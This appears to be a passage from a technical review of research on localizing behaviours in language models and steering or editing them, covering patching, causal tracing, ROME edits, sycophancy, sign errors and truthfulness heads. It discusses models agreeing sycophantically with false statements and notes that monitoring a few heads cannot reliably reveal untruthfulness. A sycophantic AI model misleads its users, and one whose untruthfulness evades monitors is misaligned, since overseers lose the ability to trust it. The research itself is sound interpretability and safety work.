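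Vectors built from English prompts also raised the share of local answers in other languages. An average of the vectors for other cultures helped too, but less than a culture's own vector. For Russia, the average raised the share from 53.2% to 69.0%, compared with 75.5% for a vector built for Russia by the same method.

This is the clearest case of transfer between tasks, but the tasks are very similar. Asking for a user's likely name or city is a way of asking where the user is from, and both tasks added the same kind of sentence. The vector may therefore mostly represent that sentence. It could also push the model away from the American option, since there was always exactly one. When Veselovsky and colleagues offered answers from five cultures, steering still helped, but less reliably. The share of local answers rose from 28.5% to 52.6% for Turkey, but only from 23.3% to 30.8% for France.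 They did not test the vector from the name task in this setting.

The size of the transfer also depends on details of the set-up. In Veselovsky and colleagues' 2025 preprint, the vector from names raised the figure for cities only from 42.6% to 66.7%.

### Patching did not choose the cultural layers

In their preprint, Veselovsky and colleagues present activation patching as the way to identify the layers for steering. They copied the residual stream at the last token from a prompt that stated the country into one that did not. The answer options were labelled with letters in the first prompt and numbers in the second. If the patched model answered with a letter, the patch had carried over a finished answer. If it answered with the number of the option local to that country, the patch had carried over the culture, and the model had still worked out the answer. This second result was most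 common from about layer 23 to layer 30 of the model's 42.

In the published version, the researchers move this analysis to an appendix and explain that they picked each vector's layer and strength by how well steering worked. For the vectors from names, they measured this on the names questions. The best layers were between 21 and 25, depending on the country, and two of the five were below the range identified by patching. Patching and the layer sweep roughly agree, but the researchers used the sweep to choose where to steer.

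The layer and strength found in a sweep on one task also worked on another, so one could tune steering on an easy task and then apply it to a harder one. But the choice of layer may not have mattered much, because steering helped at most layers from about 19 to 28. The study also includes no comparison with random vectors.

Steering with a vector at layer 25 lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and by 8 to 11 on TruthfulQA. On the 24 TruthfulQA questions about stereotypes, accuracy fell from 83% to an average of 69%. The sample is small, but the drop is a reason to check for new biases when a vector makes a model more sensitive to culture.

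### How similar the tasks were

| Study | Source and target | Taken from the source task | Fitted to the target task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Different skills, such as reasoning about families and avoiding misconceptions | Heads | Direction and strength | Up to 10 points lost on TruthfulQA, little on CLUTRR |
| Sahin and colleagues, belief prompts | Same structure, different content | Direction | Heads and strength | 75% to 111% of the effect of the belief direction |
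| Sahin and colleagues, belief direction on other prompts | Same structure, different content | Heads and direction | Strength | 68% of the own-direction effect on photographs, 36% on code |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, names to cities | Two questions about where the user is from | Layer, direction and strength | Nothing | As good as a vector from all four types of question |

The most complete transfer was between the most similar tasks, but this is only suggestive because the studies used different models, interventions and measures. The theory-of-mind study allows a fairer comparison because it used the same model, heads and method throughout. In that study, the belief direction had more effect on the photograph task, whose stories closely resembled the belief stories, than on code.

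By this standard, it is hard to justify using antonyms as a proxy for fairness. The belief and code tasks both require the model to distinguish an old value from a current one, even though the tasks look unrelated. Antonyms and fairness have no obvious requirement in common.

### Sycophancy is the closest case to a social value

Some researchers have used vectors or heads found on other tasks to control sycophancy, which is a social behaviour even when it concerns facts. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) took existing vectors that make a model adopt a role, such as a critic's, and added them at one layer to reduce sycophancy. Vectors for roles that involve doubt and scrutiny reduced it 68% to 98% as much as a vector built for that purpose, according to a summary in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026). They did not make the model less accurate when the user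 was right.

The role vectors pointed in largely different directions from the sycophancy vector. More than one direction can therefore control the same behaviour, so successful transfer does not show that two behaviours share a representation. A sceptical role is also an obvious way to reduce excessive agreement, so this is not much like using an antonym task to choose where to steer.

The best evidence that heads found on a factual task can matter for a social behaviour comes from Pandey, who switched off the heads that were on both the list for sycophancy and the list for false statements. In Gemma 2 2B, this raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%. The two lists were almost the same in this model, so switching off the heads on the factual list alone would probably have had a similar effect.

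Switching off the same heads barely changed the model's accuracy at judging facts (69% before, 70% after). This is possible because Pandey's ranking did not depend on the heads' effect on the answer. The heads found on the factual task therefore mattered more for sycophancy than for the factual task itself.

There are two reasons not to expect the same for fairness. This kind of sycophancy involves agreeing with a false statement, so a signal that something is false is directly relevant to it, but a biased hiring decision doesn't have to involve one. The intervention also made the model worse, and it is usually easier to damage a behaviour by switching off heads than to improve it by changing the same heads.

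Niranjan and colleagues did go from antonyms to values, but without the comparison with other layers that could show whether antonyms helped.

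## Does patching predict where control works on the same behaviour?

Even if antonyms and fairness depended on the same heads, steering at those heads would help only if the parts of the model that matter for a behaviour are also good places to change it. Researchers can test this without a proxy task by localizing a behaviour and then trying to change that same behaviour at many sites. In most tests so far, localization has poorly predicted where the change works.

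### Tracing facts and editing them in GPT-J

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose which layer to edit with ROME, their method for rewriting facts. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right place, but Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that edits at other layers might have worked too. They tested whether a fact is easiest to edit at the layers where tracing locates it.

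They used 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact and layer, they measured the share of the lost probability that came back when they restored the clean MLP outputs in a window of five layers. This is the tracing effect $T$. They then used ROME to make the model give a false answer, repeating the edit at different layers, and scored each edit by how far it raised the false answer's probability $p$:

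$$S = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raised the probability from 0.02 to 0.51 would score 0.5, because it achieved half of the possible increase.

Tracing was a poor guide to which facts were easier to edit at layer 6 of GPT-J, the usual layer for ROME. The correlation between a fact's tracing effect and how easily it could be edited there was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero.

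Hase and colleagues also fitted a regression to the scores for every fact $i$ and layer $\ell$:

$$S_{i\ell} = a_\ell + b_\ell T_{i\ell} + \text{error}$$

Here $a_\ell$ allows some layers to be easier to edit than others, regardless of the fact, and $b_\ell$ measures how much the tracing effect adds within a layer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, the tracing effect alone 1.6%, and the two together 94.8%.

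The contrast is smaller than these figures suggest. ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, layer 28. Most of the 94.7% therefore probably reflects failures at layer 28, and there was little other variation for tracing to predict. But tracing did not do much better at predicting whether the edit also worked on paraphrases of the prompt, where scores varied more. The layer explained 27.9% of the variance in those scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%.

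Tracing predicted edit success no better for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Hase and colleagues looked at these facts separately because every layer might have held part of each fact. The main result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second set of facts, and for a localization method that sets activations to zero instead of restoring them.

### Editing tasks that look more like tracing

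Tracing restores the true answer to a damaged prompt, whereas ROME makes the model give a false answer to an intact one. Hase and colleagues suspected that this mismatch might explain the result, so they designed four variants of the editing problem that are closer to tracing. They tested each variant using ROME, MEMIT (a related method that spreads the edit over several layers), and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. The table uses their example, a prompt asking where the Autonomous University of Madrid is. The last column shows the most variance that tracing explained beyond the layer alone, for any of the four methods.

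| Editing problem | Prompt | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection (the original) | Intact | Make "Sweden" more probable | 0.2% |
| Tracing Reversal | Intact | Make the model give the answer it gave when the name was noisy | 1.5% |
| Fact Erasure | Intact | Make "Spain" less probable | 0.3% |
| Fact Amplification | Intact | Make "Spain" more probable | 1.1% |
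| Fact Forcing | Noise added to the university's name | Make "Spain" more probable | 3.2% |

Fact Erasure is the most surprising failure, because knowing where a model stores a fact ought to help with removing it. Only Fact Forcing showed a clear relationship between tracing results and editing success, and only with fine-tuning. Fact Amplification has the same aim but uses a prompt without noise, so the noise must cause the difference. Tracing therefore gives a little information about where to restore a missing fact in a noisy prompt, but nobody needs to do that in practice. Even for Fact Forcing, Hase and colleagues concluded that ignoring the tracing results and always editing an early-to-middle layer was better.

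### Can one layer override the others?

Tracing placed many facts in GPT-J outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit. Some appeared to be in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20, yet edits at layers 4 to 9 still changed them. Hase and colleagues write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do," and suggest that an edit at one layer can override what the model has accumulated over five or ten others.

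If this is right, tracing can correctly identify where a model stores a fact and still be little help in choosing where to edit it. Hase and colleagues note that models usually break when their layers are swapped, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream. They left this difficulty with their own hypothesis for later work.

Another possibility is that tracing misidentifies where the facts are stored. This is hard to rule out because, as *LACUNA* (2026) explains, researchers who don't know which weights encode a fact can only compare a localization method with other methods that might also be wrong. *LACUNA* addresses this by fixing where a model will store new information before the model sees it. It also cites later work that extended the negative result to unlearning, in which researchers try to make a model forget something.

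*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues that the problem is the type of localization. It says causal tracing tends to find the components that extract a fact for the answer, while the earlier MLPs that look the fact up are better places for a lasting edit. If so, a more detailed account of how the model recalls facts could help in choosing where to edit, even when a ranking of patching effects does not.

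Hase and colleagues provide strong evidence about causal tracing and MLP edits, but they did not test steering. Both of their models are small by current standards, and all their prompts are short factual statements or questions.

### Patching and steering compared layer by layer

*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) compared patching and steering in four models, using facts that change over time. At each layer, it measured how often patching changed the answer and how well steering recovered the right one. In three models, the layers with the largest patching effects were among the worst for steering, with rank correlations of −0.67, −0.82 and −0.98. In the fourth, a Llama model, steering worked about equally well at every layer, so the correlation was zero.

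Steering often worked well in early layers where patching did almost nothing. This could be because a late patch copies an almost finished answer, while a steering vector needs later layers to act on it. In three of these models, choosing the layer with the highest patching score would have been worse than choosing a layer at random. The estimate for the smallest one is rough because its patching test set had only ten relevant cases.

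Patching has been more useful for predicting which tasks can be steered at all. Nadaf found that on four tasks where steering worked well, including antonyms and plurals, patching fully restored the answer at some layer in four or five of the six models. On two tasks where steering vectors failed, spelling a word backwards and reversing a sentiment, patching restored nothing at any layer in five of the six. Both results may partly reflect whether the models can do the tasks. Patching was misleading for comparing models, because it restored the answer less often in the instruction-tuned Gemma than in the Llama models, although steering was more accurate in Gemma.

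### Sign errors in five models

Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, compared models instead of layers. They studied a one-token mistake, in which a model writes a minus sign instead of a plus or the reverse. In their opening example, Qwen 2.5 72B calculates a determinant as 323 instead of 83 because of one wrong sign, although the rest of its arithmetic is correct.

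They used two tasks in which sign errors are common: determinants of 4×4 matrices, where the terms alternate in sign, and integration by parts, where each use of the formula introduces a minus sign. They gave each model its own solution up to the sign and measured its lead, the logit of the sign it had written minus the logit of the other sign.

They localized the decision without patching. They used the logit lens to find the layer where the lead was largest, and direct logit attribution to measure how much each layer's output adds directly to the lead. In every model and on both tasks, the lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers for at least 70% of the errors.

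They then tried to change the sign. They took the direction $\hat{d}$ in activation space that raises the logit of minus and lowers that of plus, and reduced how much of it certain late layers wrote:

$$h \leftarrow h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

Here $h$ is a layer's output at the token before the sign. If $h$ has a component of 4 in the minus direction, $\alpha = 1$ removes it, and $\alpha = 3$ changes it to −8. The size of the change therefore depends on the component already in the layer's output, whereas an ordinary steering vector adds the same amount each time.

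The researchers chose layers, directions and pass marks on 1,000 discovery cases, then tested them on 2,253 new ones. The table shows the results for held-out errors where the model wrote a minus, with the intervention at two late layers and $\alpha = 3$.

| Model | Determinant errors with a late peak | Signs flipped, determinants | Signs flipped, integration by parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 72% | 17 of 41 (41%) | 15 of 28 (54%) |
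| Qwen 2.5 72B | 80% | 6 of 25 (24%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% | 42 of 121 (35%) | 13 of 14 (93%) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 95% | 39 of 114 (34%) | 39 of 56 (70%) |
| Phi-4 14B | 97% | 5 of 122 (4%) | 3 of 68 (4%) |

The flip rate ranged from 4% to 93%, though the 93% comes from only 14 cases. Phi-4 decided late more consistently than the other models on determinants, and in every case on integration by parts, but it was by far the hardest to steer.

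In the other four models, localization led to a working intervention. A random direction of the same size flipped only one of 923 errors across the discovery and held-out cases, so the effect depended on the direction, not on general disruption.

It is less clear that the late layers were the best places to intervene. Agarwal and colleagues compared them with middle layers. In Llama, with $\alpha = 2$, intervening at layer 79 alone flipped 32 of 204 determinant errors, while intervening at layer 50 flipped two. But the formula only scales what a layer already writes in the minus direction, so the intervention is weak at a layer that writes little in that direction. A vector built separately for the middle layers might have worked there.

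### What the predictions made in advance add

Agarwal and colleagues preregistered six predictions for each model in a public record before they looked at that model's held-out results. They scored 29 of the 30 predictions, and 23 passed. Four of the six that failed were for Gemma, where the layers they had fixed in advance were not the best ones.

They predicted that the intervention would fail on Phi-4, and it did, so it is unlikely that they picked out an accidental failure afterwards. But they had used the discovery cases to set the pass marks, so the prediction does not show that anyone could have foreseen Phi-4's resistance from localization alone.

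### Why Phi-4 resisted

Phi-4 gave the wrong sign a much larger lead over the right one than the other models did. Its median lead on determinant errors was 17.8 logits in the discovery cases, compared with roughly 5.5 to 7.5 in Gemma, Llama and Qwen and at most 3 in Mistral. A lead of 17.8 logits makes the wrong sign about 54 million times as probable as the right one.

In Phi-4, the intervention at $\alpha = 3$ reduced the wrong sign's lead on determinants to roughly 58% of its original size. That typically leaves a lead of about 10 logits, so the wrong sign is still some 30,000 times as probable as the right one. The only two discovery cases that flipped had the smallest leads, 3.5 and 3.75.

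Phi-4 also wrote the sign in many layers. On determinants, 15 MLPs between layers 24 and 39 added to the lead, and the two layers where the researchers intervened accounted for only 19% of what the MLPs added. Replacing the outputs of all 15 with their averages reduced the lead by just 1.34 logits. Either other components, such as attention heads, also maintained the lead, or later parts of the network compensated for the loss.

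Stronger interventions flipped some of Phi-4's errors. With $\alpha = 12$, intervening at one layer flipped 12 of 57 determinant errors. When the researchers set the strength for each case from its measured response, intervening at both layers together flipped five of ten. The direction therefore did affect the sign in Phi-4, but at a strength few people would want to use.

Because only one model resisted, the study can't separate the effects of its large lead and its many layers. Agarwal and colleagues state that both properties can only be measured by intervening, which seems too strong. The lead is visible in the model's output probabilities, and direct logit attribution had already shown the sign-writing spread evenly over Phi-4's late layers. Calling Phi-4 the best-localized model is also debatable. Its errors peaked most reliably in the last quarter of its network, but that quarter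 spans ten layers, and the decision was less concentrated within them than in the other models. A finer measure of localization might have partly predicted Phi-4's resistance.

Agarwal and colleagues also propose that the type of layer predicts how easy a model is to steer. Some layers always push towards a minus sign, regardless of what the model is writing, while others amplify whichever sign the model has already chosen. They expect the first type to respond to the intervention and the second to resist it. Their results don't fit this well. Llama's final layers amplify, yet its errors flipped more often on both tasks than Qwen's, even though Qwen has the clearest examples of layers that always push towards minus.

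### The same layers failed under patching

Agarwal and colleagues also tried patching at some late layers. In runs where a model was about to write the wrong sign, they replaced a layer's output with its average output from correct solutions. At layer 79 in Llama, this corrected only 8 of 189 errors after they matched the two sets of runs for the sign written. Reducing the minus direction at layers 77 and 79 flipped 71 of the 189. The numbers are not directly comparable, because the second intervention was stronger and used two layers. Still, someone relying on this patching test would probably have rejected a site where steering worked.

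Patching found little because these layers do much the same thing whether the model is right or wrong. They write a plus or minus sign, and their output doesn't show whether that sign is wrong. Comparing runs where the model writes plus with runs where it writes minus might have ranked these layers highly.

For the same reason, the intervention changed correct minus signs as well as wrong ones. In Llama, it broke 131 of 138 correct determinant steps that needed a minus, but none of the 72 that needed a plus. The site gave control over which sign the model wrote, but not over whether the sign was correct. Steering a hiring decision could go wrong in the same way if the vector favoured one group of candidates whatever their qualifications.

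### A small trial dose as a predictor

If localization is a weak guide, one alternative is to try the intervention at low strength first. Jing, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Memory Localization*, tested this on 3,000 questions from nine datasets, mostly with Qwen3 1.7B. For each question, they built directions that separate a correct statement from an incorrect one, such as whether a process takes 72.0 or 56.6 seconds. They added these directions at layer 7 or 11 and measured how far the model's preference between the two answers moved.

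They wanted to predict eight outcomes of steering at strengths of 0.25 and 0.5, including whether the preference moved as intended and whether the model got worse at related questions. They started with basic information, such as the dataset and the model's initial preference, then added either static localization features or the model's response to a trial at a strength of only 0.1. The static features, which included how well the activations separated the two answers, did not come from patching and mainly measured how easily the answer could be read from the activations.

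The table gives the average AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen case where the outcome occurred above a randomly chosen one where it did not. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Tested on new | Basic information | With static localization | With the trial dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 0.686 | 0.688 | 0.848 |
| Datasets | 0.645 | 0.644 | 0.841 |
| Subject areas | 0.642 | 0.641 | 0.838 |

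In two other models, with 2 and 3 billion parameters, static localization helped slightly more, but the trial dose still added far more.

A weak version of an intervention predicts a stronger version mostly by extrapolation, since both use the same vector at the same layer. The weak trial is still useful because it takes little compute. In a test on 100 new questions, Jing and colleagues used two trial doses per direction and layer to choose a strength or to leave the model alone. This needed about 2.6 evaluations, compared with 26 for trying every strength. When the aim was to weaken an answer, this method harmed related questions in 1.8% of cases, compared with 6.0% for a fixed strength.

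The study does not show that a trial dose can find the best layer in a whole model, because Jing and colleagues had already narrowed the choice to two layers by measuring how strongly steering moved the answers. The steering was also weak. At layer 7, the best type of direction produced the intended shift in 13.1% of cases, compared with 9.5% for random directions. When the models wrote freely, steering did not reliably turn wrong answers into right ones.

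### A sweep on training cases worked on new ones

Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, tried the full intervention at a range of layers. They studied agents that ask unnecessary questions. For example, an agent told to send the draft addressed to Sam may ask which draft the user means, even when there is only one such draft. Four of the five models asked unnecessary questions in more than 80% of clear requests, and the fifth, Phi-4, did so in 36%.

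At each layer, they trained a probe to predict whether the agent would ask or act, and took the probe's direction $d$ (scaled to length 1) as the one to steer along. They then set the activation's position along $d$ to a chosen value $t$, without changing anything else:

$$h' = h + (t - h \cdot d)\,d$$

If the position averaged 6 when an agent asked and 2 when it acted, the milder of their two doses would set it to 2. The stronger dose would set it to −2, overshooting by the gap of 4 between the averages. They chose the layer and dose that flipped the largest number of unnecessary questions in the training cases, then tested that choice once on new cases.

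| Model | Chosen layer | New cases | Flipped, stronger dose | Flipped, milder dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 28 of 36 | 74 | 97% | 20% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21 of 26 | 76 | 83% | 12% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 21 of 32 | 79 | 72% | 20% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 22 of 40 | 81 | 95% | 16% |
| Phi-4 14B | 22 of 40 | 24 | 100% | 75% |

This procedure is a layer sweep, so it measured control directly instead of inferring it from localization. The results suggest that a sweep on training cases can find a site that also works on new cases of the same kind. The chosen layer ranged from 55% to 81% of the way through the network, so a layer found in one model would be a poor guide to another.

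The high flip rates depended on the stronger dose, but Zavattari and colleagues used random directions only with the recipe for the milder dose. Those directions flipped nothing at the chosen layers, but they are a weak control because they barely moved the activations. The models were also not a random sample, since the researchers considered 13 model families and kept the five that sometimes asked and sometimes acted on clear requests.

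Phi-4 resisted intervention in the sign study, but here all 24 of its unnecessary questions flipped, so that resistance was not a general property of the model. The two studies differ in behaviour, layer, direction and type of intervention, and any of these could explain the contrast. Zavattari and colleagues intervened at layer 22, before most of the layers that wrote the sign in the other study. Nobody has yet tested whether a vector built for that depth would also correct Phi-4's signs.

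### Readable long before it was causal

The probes could first predict whether an agent would ask a question at a layer well before the one where steering worked. In Qwen, steering flipped no questions at layers 12 and 20, 23% at layer 24 and 97% at layer 28. Steering at the first layer where the decision was readable would have been far too early, as in Okamoto and Sarti's study of expertise.

Zavattari and colleagues also trained probes to detect whether the request was ambiguous. In four of the models, the probes showed that the model represented the request as clear even when it went on to ask a question. Moving that representation further towards "clear" stopped at most one of 74 questions in Qwen and none of 76 in Gemma. Steering ambiguity therefore had almost no effect, even though it was easy to find in the activations and is the obvious concept to steer if an agent asks too many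 questions.

Steering also depended on the direction used, even at the right layer. At Gemma's chosen layer, the milder dose flipped nine of 76 questions along the direction from the ask-or-act probe, and all 76 along a direction built by telling the model always to ask or never to ask. In Qwen, the ask-or-act direction did better, flipping 15 of 74 questions while the other direction flipped five. A sweep that tests only one type of direction could therefore make a layer look ineffective when another direction would work there.

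### Sites for steering were not reliable sites for training

Zavattari and colleagues then tried to make the change permanent. They trained a small set of extra weights on corrected examples, either in just the layers around the site where steering worked or throughout the model. They required the training to at least halve the number of times a simulated supervisor had to step in, without making the agent much less willing to ask useful questions or noticeably less capable.

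Training only the layers around the site met these criteria in all three repetitions for Qwen and one of three for Phi-4, but in none for the other three models. In Gemma, it produced an agent that never asked anything, even when the request was ambiguous. Training every layer failed all three times for Qwen but passed nine of ten times across the other models. Jing and colleagues also found that the features they used to predict steering transferred only weakly to ROME edits.

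Zavattari and colleagues tried to predict when training only the layers around the site would succeed, first from the angle between the ask-or-act direction and the reply-style direction, then from the depth of the site. They wrote down each rule's predictions for models they had not yet trained, and both rules failed.

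## How much does the choice of site matter?

Localization is only worth the effort if some sites are clearly better for steering than others. When researchers steered for truthfulness with simple steering vectors, well-chosen attention heads did far better than random ones, but when they optimized the edits by training, random heads did about as well.

### Choosing heads for truthfulness

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, wanted to stop LLaMA 7B from repeating the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests for. They paired its 817 questions with true and false answers, making 5,918 pairs in all, and trained a probe on each attention head to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance (50%), while the best reached 83.3% accuracy.

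They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted each head's output $z$ towards its average on true answers:

$$z \leftarrow z + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\theta$ is the direction from the head's average on false answers to its average on true ones, $\sigma$ is how much the head's outputs vary along that direction, and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. A model can be perfectly truthful by answering "I have no comment" every time, so the main score multiplies truthfulness by informativeness. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, steering raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1%.

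Li and colleagues also tried steering every head. In LLaMA 7B, with the best strength for each method, this raised the score from 30.5% to 35.4%, while steering only the selected heads raised it to 42.3%. Steering fewer heads therefore helped, but this comparison can't show whether a different set of 48 heads would have done as well.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, added the missing comparison with random heads. They reproduced the method in Alpaca 7B with the 16 heads, out of 1,024, that probes ranked best, then repeated it with 16 random sets of 16 heads, trying a range of strengths each time. Steering the probe-selected heads scored much higher (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and steering the random ones often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.

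Wang and Veitch suspected that this advantage came partly from the vectors. The probes and the steering vectors use the same activations, so if a head's outputs barely differ between true and false answers, its probe will be inaccurate and its average difference will be mostly noise. *IDEEA* (2026) similarly argues for leaving such heads alone, because steering them makes the model less useful without producing the intended change. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that simple steering tended to work best at layers where the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions, which is also where their average should contain the least noise.

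### Random heads catch up when training optimizes the edit

A difference of means also ignores what later layers will do with the vector. Wang and Veitch wanted to know the best result that any edit at a given set of heads could achieve, so they trained the edit:

1. They took a question with one truthful and one untruthful answer.
2. They measured how much more the edited model favoured the truthful answer than the original model did.
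3. They adjusted the edit to bring this increase closer to a fixed target, and repeated the process over 6,560 training pairs.
4. Throughout, they allowed the edit to write only through the chosen heads.

For question $x_i$ with truthful answer $y_i^{+}$ and untruthful answer $y_i^{-}$, this amounts to minimizing

$$\sum_i \left[\log\frac{\pi(y_i^{+}\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^{+}\mid x_i)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_i^{-}\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^{-}\mid x_i)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right]^2$$

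where $\pi$ is the edited model's probability and $\pi_0$ the original's. The last term is the target. With $\tau = 0.1$ it equals 5, so the edit should make the truthful answer about 148 times ($e^5$) as probable relative to the untruthful one as it was before.

The edit changes the residual stream $x$ after a layer's heads have run:

$$x \leftarrow x + (a \cdot o)\,W b$$

Here $o$ contains the outputs of all the heads in the layer, and $W$ is the matrix that maps them into the residual stream. The vector $b$ is zero except at the chosen heads, so $Wb$ works like a steering vector added through those heads. The product $a \cdot o$ sets its strength, which can vary from token to token. Training adjusts both $a$ and $b$.

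At the 16 heads chosen by probes, the trained edit worked about as well as one trained across all the heads. But trained edits at random heads often worked just as well, so this result is not strong evidence that truthfulness is located in the chosen heads. Wang and Veitch used the same random sets of heads that had mostly failed with simple vectors, so the earlier failures were due to the vectors, not the heads.

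They then trained edits at 24 randomly chosen single heads. Five of these edits matched the edit trained across all heads, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe. If the sample is representative, about 210 of the model's 1,024 heads would work, although with so few tests the true number could be from about 70 to 430.

"Single head" slightly overstates how confined these edits were. Wang and Veitch restricted $b$, but not $a$, to the chosen head, so the strength of the edit could depend on all 32 heads in the layer. The site still mattered when the edit could write through only one head, since the other 19 heads also fell short. This evidence comes from one behaviour in one fairly old model, but random heads also did nearly as well as selected ones when Yin and colleagues trained offsets for TruthfulQA in Llama 2 13B.

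The heads chosen by probes kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, even with trained edits. Those questions compare the probabilities of fixed answers, which the model might never write by itself. Evaluating steering only with multiple-choice questions could therefore overstate how much the site matters for the text the model generates.

### Why successful steering is weak evidence for a site

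Suppose that exactly one of Alpaca's 1,024 heads were responsible for truthfulness, and that a trained edit at that head would always work. Before any test, a randomly picked head has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being the right one. If edits also work at 5 in 24 of the other heads, a success multiplies the odds by

$$\frac{1}{5/24} = 4.8$$

which raises the chance to only about 1 in 214. With 16 heads at a time, where random sets often worked as well as the selected one, a success would change the odds even less. A success is strong evidence only if the same intervention would usually fail elsewhere.

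Steering random heads with simple vectors usually failed, so success with these vectors was more informative about the site. But a difference of means works poorly wherever the activations barely distinguish the two kinds of answer. Success may therefore mostly show that the distinction is easy to measure at that site, not that the model depends on it.

A failed edit can mislead too. Agarwal and colleagues point out that editing a site tests both whether the localization is right and whether the rest of the network counteracts the change. In Qwen, for example, some layers counteracted the minus sign that other layers wrote, and the intervention left those opposing layers untouched.

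Wang and Veitch argue that a behaviour is not usefully localized at a site that works no better than a random one. They are right about monitoring, because if many other heads can make a model untruthful, watching 16 heads will not reliably reveal untruthfulness. But their first experiment shows that a list of heads can be useful for steering without being the only one that works. Someone who had only simple vectors would have done much better with the heads chosen by probes than with random ones.

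### Localizing on whole answers

Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, compared ways of choosing heads for behaviours that show up across a whole answer and not in one particular word. They used Qwen1.5 14B, OLMo 2 13B and SOLAR 10.7B, and built 50 pairs of prompts for each of three tasks:

| Task | Original prompt | Contrasting prompt |
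|---|---|---|
| Making the model refuse | Asks how to plant a flower | Asks how to plant a bomb |
| Reducing sycophancy | The user loves a haiku and asks for a critique | The user hates the haiku and asks for a critique |
| Switching to verse | Tells the model to respond in prose | Tells it to respond in verse |

They first let the model answer both prompts. They then ran the original prompt again, replaced one head's output $z_{\text{orig}}$ with its output $z_{\text{contrast}}$ from the contrasting prompt, and measured which of the two complete answers the patched model favoured:

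$$\begin{aligned}\text{IE} ={}& \log \pi(r_{\text{contrast}} \mid p_{\text{orig}},\, z_{\text{orig}} \leftarrow z_{\text{contrast}}) \\ &- \log \pi(r_{\text{orig}} \mid p_{\text{orig}},\, z_{\text{orig}} \leftarrow z_{\text{contrast}})\end{aligned}$$

Here $p_{\text{orig}}$ is the original prompt, and $r_{\text{orig}}$ and $r_{\text{contrast}}$ are the two answers. The log probability of an answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the score depends on the whole answer. For example (with invented numbers), if patching one head gives the verse answer a log probability of −210 and the prose answer −190, the head scores −20. A head that gives −205 and −192 scores −13 and ranks higher. The usual indirect effect also subtracts the result without a patch. This formula leaves that out, which doesn't change the ranking because the unpatched result is the same for every head.

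The main argument for a proxy task such as antonyms is that the target behaviour has no single right answer to measure. This method weakens that argument, because a researcher could use it to localize fairness with pairs of fair and unfair answers. The result would depend on how well those pairs isolate fairness.

### The advantage depends on the steering method

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered the top-ranked heads in three ways. One added a difference of means, another replaced each head's output with its average on the contrasting prompts (mean steering), and the third applied a small trained edit called ReFT. They tried 12 shares of heads, from 1% to 100%, each at ten strengths. A language model judged each answer, which counted as a success only if it showed the intended behaviour, stayed on topic and was fluent.

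Averaged over all these settings, the success rate was 40% for heads chosen by patching, 34% for heads chosen by probes and 27% for random heads. A fast approximation to patching also reached 40%. Ranking heads by the effect of switching them off gave 26%, so not every causal method of choosing heads did better than random selection.

The next table separates the three ways of steering. The last column shows how often at least one of the three causal methods significantly beat a baseline in 18 comparisons (three models, three tasks and two baselines, which were probes and random heads).

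| Steering method | Heads chosen by patching | Heads chosen by probes | Random heads | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 51% | 37% | 32% | 94% |
| Mean steering | 39% | 37% | 27% | 78% |
| ReFT (trained) | 31% | 29% | 24% | 44% |

The advantage of chosen heads over random ones fell from 19 percentage points with a difference of means to about 8 with trained edits. This fits the results for truthfulness, since training can find a useful direction even at heads where the difference of means works poorly. In OLMo, with trained edits at 2% of heads and the best strength for each set, editing random heads produced verse every time, and editing heads chosen by patching did so 96% of the time.

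The last column slightly favors localization, because any of three methods could win a comparison. The significance tests also treat the 120 combinations of strength and share of heads as separate observations, although all of them use the same 50 prompts and the same rankings.

The averages include many settings that are too weak or so strong that they ruin the text, so they don't show how well each method works at its best. In OLMo, for instance, trained edits mostly worked best at low strengths. The best result at each number of heads is more useful to anyone who can tune the strength. The next table gives these results for making Qwen refuse with a difference of means.

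| Share of heads steered | Heads chosen by patching | Heads chosen by probes | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 80% | 18% | 44% |
| 5% | 90% | 56% | 68% |
| 10% | 88% | 34% | 94% |
| 50% | 88% | 86% | 90% |
| 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

Choosing heads by patching helped a lot when only a few heads were used, but random heads did as well at 10%. Heads chosen by probes did worse than random ones at 3%, 5% and 10%, even though probes had worked well for truthfulness. The figures for random heads are rough, since success fell from 44% with 3% of heads to 24% with 4%, evidently because of which heads were drawn.

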